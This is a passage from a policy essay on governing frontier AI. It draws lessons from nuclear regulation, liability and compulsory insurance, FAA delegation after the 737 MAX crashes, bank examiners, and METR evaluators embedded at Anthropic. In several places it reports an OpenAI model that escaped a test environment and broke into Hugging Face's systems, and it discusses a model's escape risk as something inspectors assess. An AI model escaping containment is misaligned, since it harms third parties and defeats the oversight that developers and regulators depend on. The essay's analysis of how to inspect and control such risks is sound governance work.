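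Strict enforcement also caused problems. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests, and the consultants found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. But three years later, Congress's auditors complained that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998, a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. The NRC then tested a new oversight system at eight reactors and adopted it in 2000. Under this system, the NRC grades problems by how much they matter for safety and responds accordingly. The industry liked it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

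### How much did regulation add to the cost?

Unit 1 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania got its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence six years later. Unit 2 got its permit in 1974 and its licence 13 years later, in 1987. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, while Unit 2 was under construction, so the longer wait looks like strong evidence that the regulator caused the delay.

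American reactors also became much more expensive to build. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares construction costs before interest, in 2010 dollars. The cheapest American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt. Those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 ended up costing between roughly $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much more slowly in France, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the early 1970s and the 2000s.

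Other researchers criticised these comparisons for leaving out interest, which hides much of the cost of delay, and for using Korean figures that came from the utility that built the reactors and were not independently audited. But even if the decline in Korean costs is exaggerated, costs there don't seem to have risen nearly as much as in the United States.

Korean companies built similar reactors repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different designs and had to alter them as the rules changed. Longstreth and colleagues cite new rules on emergency cooling in the 1970s, which closed one plant and forced redesigns at others. They think consistent rules matter a great deal, because an industry can only lower its costs by building the same designs repeatedly. South Korea regulates its reactors too, so the comparison doesn't show that safety rules make nuclear power unaffordable.

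*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines why nuclear construction costs rose in the United States. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Safety requirements seem to account for about a third of the cost increase up to 1987.

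If a plant's cost rose from 100 to 300 and the rules caused a third of the rise, removing those rules would lower the cost only to about 233. The true share could be higher, because a rule that stops work partway also leads to more supervision and idle workers, which look like bad management in the accounts. But utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and financing became harder. Cheap gas helped end a second wave of orders in the 2000s.

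I think regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, and that changing the rules during construction was probably worse than having strict ones. An AI developer can modify software more cheaply than a utility can move a pipe, but if a regulator changed its requirements halfway through a training run, the developer might have to repeat months of expensive computing.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

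Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC to move faster. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required it to update its mission so that it would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, and the order enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the agency can collect. The order also called for staff cuts outside areas such as new reactor licensing, a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and a "wholesale revision" of the rules by November 2026.

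The revision includes 27 sets of new rules affecting 47 regulations, according to a September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal is more than 550 pages long. It would double the length of licence renewals to 40 years and let companies start building parts of a plant that don't affect safety before they have a permit, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC says this proposal could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. Another proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible staffing in control rooms, according to Martucci's *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (2026).

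Some changes are final. Contested hearings now start while staff are still reviewing an application, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to new designs and other important safety questions. Other rules are late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a non-profit that tracks them, lists final rules on radiation and environmental review for February 2027.

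Supporters can point to faster decisions that seem to have kept the technical review intact. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. Longstreth and colleagues agree that the advisory committee shouldn't have to review the tenth copy of a familiar reactor. They worry more about deadlines without enough staff to meet them. Understaffed agencies have sometimes met a deadline by delaying the date from which it is counted.

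The radiation proposal is more controversial. The NRC assumes that any dose of radiation may do harm in proportion to its size, so it has required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The proposal would keep the limits and the assumption but replace the open-ended duty with fixed steps. Critics of that duty say it makes companies spend money on reductions too small to have any measurable benefit. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, wants longer studies of people's health before the standard changes. Lawmakers regulating AI face the same choice between a fixed limit and a duty to keep improving, but nobody has a unit for measuring AI risk.

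Opponents also fear for the NRC's independence. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules, so the agency can't show draft text to the public as early as it used to, and Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners. Hanson particularly objects to letting the Energy and Defense Departments approve new reactors at their own sites. Those departments work less openly than the NRC, and their reviews are either just as rigorous, in which case they shouldn't be much faster, or less rigorous, in which case the public has no reason to trust them. An NRC rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, now lets companies use such approvals to support applications for commercial licences. Because the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, this partly undoes the 1974 separation of regulation from promotion.

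In June, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied to such worries that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). The parties in Congress agree on some changes to nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that in September a House committee unanimously advanced six bills on nuclear licensing, staffing and oversight.

Serious accidents are so rare that it is too early to know whether the reforms have made reactors less safe. Even if the annual risk of a serious accident at each of 100 reactors rose from one in 50,000 to one in 14,000, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 93%. A few years without a serious accident will therefore be only weak evidence that the reforms are safe, and an AI regulator that relaxed its rules would have the same difficulty judging whether it had made a mistake.

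### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Much of this literature is about arms races and treaties, but a newer group of papers looks at domestic safety rules, including licensing and liability (the American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers reactor accidents). Hatz finds these papers quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on what other industries have learned. That is partly because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so people who thought the comparison useless were less likely to be included.

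Critics of the comparison often begin by pointing out that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and give off radiation that inspectors can detect. The closest thing in AI is the advanced chip. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are easier to hide, but their supply depends on fewer companies, which makes it easier to control. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items on the main nuclear export control list, compared with one to three for many steps in the chip supply chain. This concentration helps a government find large training runs, but it helps much less once a model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

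Reactors take years to build, which gives officials time to review them. A developer that starts two frontier training runs a year would start three during an 18-month review. An AI regulator would therefore have to do most of its work in advance, by approving a company's methods and security, and then decide on each model quickly.

Reactor physics is also well understood, and the basic design of most American reactors dates from the industry's early days. Even so, when Congress asked the NRC in 2019 for a licensing route that works for other designs, the NRC took seven years to finish it. AI developers change their methods much faster than that. Hatz reports that several researchers want developers to set acceptable levels of risk in advance and show that they stay below them. That is a sensible goal, but without something like the generator tests, developers can't show with much confidence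 that they have met it.

The difference that worries me most is that AI models can be copied. A reactor stays closed once the NRC closes it, but no official can recall a model whose trained parameters are public or stolen. Hatz cites researchers who point out that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent of this. Deciding whether to release a model therefore matters more than the equivalent decision for a reactor.

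The lessons about institutions depend less on physics. A regulator that also promotes an industry will have trouble convincing people that its decisions are honest, in AI as in nuclear power. Several papers in Hatz's review recommend a single outside body with technical expertise, while Guha and colleagues prefer to build on existing agencies. The nuclear record gives some support to a single body for frontier models, since resident inspectors and probabilistic analysis would be hard to run across several agencies.

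Shared incident reports are probably the easiest practice to copy. One of the papers suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. The stuck valve in Ohio did little damage, which is partly why nobody at Three Mile Island heard about it. A model that briefly escapes its test environment and does no harm is the same sort of event, and other developers would want to know how it got out.

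## Could liability and insurance do the work?

An agency that licenses drugs or reactors has to judge a risk before it harms anyone, whereas a liability rule leaves that judgement to the company and makes it pay if it was wrong. In the earlier example, a company skips a test that costs 5, although its model has a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of damage, because the damage would fall on other people. If the victims can sue and collect, releasing the model untested costs the company 20 on average, so testing is in its own interest. No official has to estimate the risk or design the test, which makes liability attractive to people who doubt that the government understands AI.

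### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect them to do the same for AI (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Skipping the test in the example would be negligent, because it costs the company 5.18, including lost sales, and prevents 18 of damage. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

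Either rule leads the company to test the model. But the test still misses one harmful model in ten, which leaves 2 of expected damage. Victims bear this damage under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. This difference can change which models reach the market. If the model would earn only 6, a company that tested it would make 0.89 on average under negligence and would release it, although society as a whole would lose 1.11. Under strict liability, the company would drop the model.

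A court applying negligence also has to know which precautions were reasonable. It can notice that a company skipped a standard test, but it is unlikely to notice that the company failed to invent a better one. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whatever precautions it took, so it has a reason to take even those that only its own engineers know about. But a developer may also hold back a useful model, because it would pay for all of the harm while other people got much of the benefit.

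### Why victims may not win

Under both rules, the victim has to show that the model caused the harm. In an essay on nuclear insurance, Reddy points out that the chain from a reactor failure to an injury is fairly easy to follow, whereas a model that contributed to a biological attack might be several steps away from the victims. Reddy suggests transparency rules, and legal presumptions so that victims would not have to prove every step.

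Everyday cases can be difficult too. If a company's chatbot invents a fact, the fault may lie in the underlying model or in the way the company set it up. Trout and colleagues think investigators often can't tell which without detailed logs.

The developer may also have little connection to the person who was hurt. Criminals misuse models, and businesses build them into products that the developer never sees. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The terms don't bind third parties. But if a third party sues the customer and wins, the customer can usually recover very little from OpenAI, except on copyright claims, so the cost falls on a business that can't fix the model.

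In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Hugging Face could deal directly with the developer, but OpenAI still held most of the evidence. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the model had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

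### When the company can't pay

If the company in the example has only 200 in assets, it can lose at most 200, even in a disaster that does 1,000 of damage.

| Rule | Company's average gain if it skips the test | If it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 4.82 |
| Negligence, company can pay 1,000 | −10 | 4.82 |
| Strict liability, company can pay 1,000 | −10 | 2.82 |
| Strict liability, company can pay 200 | 6 | 4.42 |

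The company skips the test again because it can't pay the damages, even if the courts work perfectly. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and raising the damages won't change its decision.

Compulsory insurance could get the company to test its model. If the company must carry cover for the full 1,000, an insurer that wants to break even will charge 20 for an untested model and 2 for a tested one. The company then loses 10 if it doesn't test and makes 2.82 if it does, so it tests.

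This works only if the insurer can find out whether the company ran the test. An insurer that can't tell has to assume the company didn't test and charge 20, and at that price the company won't release anything, even though a tested model would have been worth having. Insurers often handle this problem by making customers pay the first part of any claim. Here that part would have to exceed 288 to make the company test, which is more than the company owns, so the insurer has to inspect.

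### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, because a bad accident could cost far more than any utility owned. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance but limits their liability.

Each reactor owner buys the most private liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The two layers come to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay more, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from, so describing the government as the scheme's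 third layer slightly overstates its commitment.

Victims don't have to work out which company was at fault, because the reactor's owner takes on all the liability. After a severe release, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, which comes close to strict liability. Payment could be slow, though, because owners contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. A full payout from the shared pool would take nearly seven years.

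No accident has yet used up the private insurance. The largest payout followed Three Mile Island, where insurers had $140 million available and spent about $71 million on claims and litigation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, though the last of the litigation didn't end until 2003, 24 years after the accident. The insurance handled this moderate accident fairly well, but that is little evidence of how the pool would cope with a terrible one.

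The pool charges a careless owner no more than a careful one. If ten AI developers split all damage equally, a developer that ran the test would save itself only 1.8 in expected damages, so it wouldn't run it. But the test would save the other nine a total of 16.2, so they would have a strong reason to make it run the test. Reddy thinks this shared exposure is part of why the utilities set up their own inspectors after Three Mile Island.

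Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving Congress or the victims to cover more than $42 billion. Defenders such as the American Nuclear Society reply that victims who won a lawsuit might not collect the money, since the utility might go bankrupt.

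The Act's liability cap subsidizes owners that could pay more than the cap, but where an owner could pay less, the Act makes more money available to victims than an ordinary lawsuit would. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely an accident above the cap is. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, so its insurers would lose money if they had to pay in full more than about once in 450 years. But nobody sells cover for damage above the $16.3 billion cap, so the likelihood of an accident that large can't be estimated from insurance prices.

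### A fund instead of lawsuits

A 1986 federal law shields vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits. People who believe a vaccine injured them apply to a federal fund instead. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the fund, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Awards cover medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

Applicants don't have to show that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list and meets its conditions, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the programme, reports about $5.6 billion in payments since 1988. Half of the 26,670 decided petitions succeeded, and a decision takes two to three years on average. In about 60% of awards, the government settled without concluding that the vaccine was to blame. For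 petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about two people per million doses distributed. (The agency's own summary gives one, but its figures of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses give two.)

A fund can also pay a much smaller share of claims. The United States has a separate fund for injuries from pandemic vaccines and treatments. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

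A similar fund for AI could help people with modest losses whose cause is hard to prove, but it wouldn't make developers more careful. A flat tax of 2 on every release would leave the company in the example with 8 if it skipped the test and about 2.86 on average if it ran the test. The vaccine fund doesn't have to deter manufacturers because they have to satisfy the FDA before they sell anything, but frontier developers face no equivalent review. Someone would also have to draw up a list of covered injuries, and there is much less evidence on AI's effects on people than on those of vaccines.

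### Nuclear-style liability for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying much of the Price-Anderson Act. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and they would have to insure against that liability up to a cap. Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less. But doing less is the right response if a model isn't worth its risks, so this objection to a higher cap isn't decisive.

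The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants compulsory insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that an insurer will check a developer honestly because it loses money if it is too lenient. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on the nuclear industry's.

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute more to a shared pool. Raising $15 billion takes about $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $3 billion from each of five developers. The largest could probably afford it, given what they spend on computing. But an AI-enabled pandemic might cost as much as COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Weil cites, roughly a thousand times the nuclear cap.

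No private insurer could pay that either. An insurer with 1,000 in capital can lose at most 1,000 in a disaster that does 100,000 of damage, so its premiums won't reflect the rest. Weil accepts this, but argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. The argument is persuasive for escapes like the one that hit Hugging Face, but less so for biological weapons, because an insurer that mostly pays for leaked data and false answers has little reason to test for that risk.

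Weil's other answer is to punish near misses. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a company's conduct causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a careless practice has a 2% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 in damage. The disaster adds 10 to the expected harm, but no company could pay for the disaster itself. A court could make the company expect to pay the same 10 by charging it an extra 500 for the small accident, since 2% of 500 is 10.

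But nobody knows whether the chance is 0.01%. If it is a tenth of that, the award should be 50, and each side will hire experts to defend its own number. In a companion paper, Trout (2024) calls punitive damages a "very oblique and noisy signal" and suspects that companies would consider spending on lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety. Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses when other developers most need to know about them. And a company with 200 in assets can't pay 500, so the proposal still needs compulsory insurance or something like it.

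A nuclear-style law would also have to define the event that triggers it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Such disputes can be expensive. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck fought its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion, and the case didn't settle until January 2024.

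### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Anaesthetists provide an encouraging example. Insurers shared malpractice claims against them with a research project, which used the claims to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping cause a sharp fall in deaths, and premiums fell too.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's summary of research by Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made superficial demands on their customers, and paid ransoms that arguably financed more attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical that AI insurers would do better.

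Trout (2025) tries to explain such differences in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for this. Trout expects that to happen most often with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. He therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary.

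A single insurer wouldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival, and American nuclear liability cover already comes from a single pool. But a mutual would be accountable to the companies it inspects. The utilities' own inspectors sometimes had to rely on the government's power to close a plant, and Trout doesn't claim that insurance can fully replace regulation. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has a financial interest in the question.

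### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI today is unintended. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, according to Trout and colleagues. This "silent" cover may compensate some victims, but it gives customers no reason to be careful with AI.

Insurers are now trying to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers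 that file an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to.

Some specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Armilla offers up to $25 million for problems such as false answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is not much for a frontier developer, given that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

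Insurers are cautious partly because one fault can affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and the same fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance a year of paying $1 billion. This is a realistic worry because three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use.

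Insurers also lack a reliable way to turn test results into prices. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* points out that a model's rate of false answers depends on the questions, the version and the business using it, and that nobody has publicly shown how such rates predict losses. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated, because they expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risks. They may be right, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

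Insurers need clear law as well as better data, because liability insurance pays what its holder legally owes. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price AI risk until the government sets clear liability standards. (Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, also sponsored the CSIS research.) If a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, a court might blame the bank, the developer of the underlying model, or neither, and an insurer covering either company has to guess how the court will rule. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, judges will decide who is liable case by case unless legislators settle it first. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, includes a liability rule.

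Insurers would benefit from almost any clear rule, but the public would not. A law that exempted developers from all liability would be clear and would make their insurance very cheap, but the company in the example would then go back to earning 10 by skipping the test.

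## Who should inspect AI developers?

Licences, safety cases and insurance all depend on someone outside the company finding out what it has done. Without checks, a regulator may approve a safety case that lists precautions the company never took. The inspector could be a government official, a private auditor hired by the developer, a private auditor authorised by the state, or one of the developer's own employees acting for the regulator.

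| Inspector | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government official | The state, often through fees on the industry | The state | Almost anything the law covers | Depends on the law; bank examiners keep their findings secret |
| Auditor the firm chooses | The firm | The firm | What the contract allows | What the contract allows |
| Auditor the state authorises | Usually the firm, sometimes a shared fund | The state, and also the firm if it may switch auditors | What the state makes the firm show | What the state's rules allow |
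| Employee acting for the regulator | The firm | The firm as employer; the regulator can withdraw the authority | Most of the firm's work, from the inside | Usually nothing; it reports to the regulator |

A private auditor has a reason to please a firm that chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, when the true share was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. The experiment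 changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But the auditors were private in both groups, so private inspection can work if the firm doesn't control it.

Until recently, outside testing of AI models mostly resembled the system that failed in Gujarat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company selected assessors, offered to pay them, and reviewed and approved their publications. The pay never depended on the results, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

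### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' own employees to check most of the many detailed requirements that a new airliner must meet. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA keeps some of the checks, ideally the novel or dangerous ones, and delegates the rest to selected employees of the manufacturer. These employees review their colleagues' tests and calculations and certify, on the FAA's behalf, that the design complies. The FAA then issues the final certificate.

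The FAA has delegated work like this for decades. It used to appoint the people who did it individually, but a 2005 rule let it authorise a unit within the company instead, and the company chose the unit's members. At Boeing, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 employees doing this work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the delegated work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

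Boeing wanted its 737 MAX to handle like older 737s so airlines wouldn't have to retrain pilots in simulators. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors. Bad readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

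The FAA's certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful during development. The FAA had also delegated more of the certification plans to Boeing, from 28 of 87 early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found no evidence that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA told the agency about a 2012 simulator result that some of them knew about. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure,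 and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Government officials made serious mistakes too. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Replacing Boeing's inspectors with government officials would not have prevented that decision.

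In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged the certification system more favorably, finding it effective and supporting delegation. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts for it on large airliners, and give them advisers within the agency. It can fine a company that interferes with them. It can't delegate checks on critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

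The changes have not fully solved the problem. In 2024 an expert panel that the law had created found that Boeing's authorised employees could still face retaliation, though Boeing had reorganised the unit to make this less likely.

### Why flying is still so safe

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that between 1968 and 1977 a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers' employees helped certify aircraft throughout, so delegating certification work to manufacturers is compatible with a very good safety record.

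But it may not deserve much of the credit. Airliners also became safer because of better engines, training and air traffic control, and because independent investigators publish the cause of almost every serious crash. A crash is hard to hide, and manufacturers can correct a fault across a whole fleet.

Delegation seems to work best on familiar questions that an engineer can answer with an agreed test, such as whether a seat is strong enough. It failed on a new system whose danger depended on an untested assumption about people. Much of what matters about a frontier model is similarly new, and there are few agreed tests. An AI regulator could sensibly let a developer's staff certify routine security checks, but it should be much more reluctant to let them decide whether a new model is likely to escape its test environment.

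### Examiners inside banks

Large American banks have had government examiners working on their premises for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, pays its examiners from fees it charges those banks, but a bank can't dismiss them or deny them access to its records. They therefore have far more power than private assessors. The nuclear industry's resident inspectors are in a similar position.

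The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, shows that inspectors need more than power and access. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank failed the next day, which was first estimated to cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion.

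The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had noticed many of the bank's problems before it failed. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating for that risk when the bank collapsed. When SVB's own model showed too much risk, its managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

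Barr blamed SVB's managers first, but also examiners who were slow to insist on changes and a shift in Fed policy that had made examiners gather more evidence before acting. SVB also grew so fast that supervision lagged behind its size, and an AI developer can change even faster.

Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, which had resident examiners. According to the OCC's own review, the examiners learned in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices but didn't properly investigate them. Bank staff went on to open millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

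Bank examiners also can't publish what they find, partly because news of a weak bank could start a run. As a result, SVB's depositors and investors never saw its ratings. AI developers have no depositors who might panic, so the case for keeping an inspector's conclusions secret is weaker, although publishing some of the evidence could help rivals or criminals.

### METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic compares its new evaluators to resident bank examiners. In October 2026, six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, received desks, equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence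 and publish their conclusions.

Having inspectors inside the company matters because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by prompting them.

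METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the internal design of its models, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can tell readers how much access it had. Evaluators with narrower assignments get less information from Anthropic and need its approval to publish.

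METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because the safeguards were good. The review was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any of it, but Anthropic did neither. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

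Redaction was a bigger problem in a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, after about eleven weeks of work and some fifteen staff interviews, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories it described in October. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions about risk but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

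Whether METR should inspect AI developers depends on its independence. Gyges, a blogger, doubts that independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), citing METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. It has only about 35 employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can throw METR out, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

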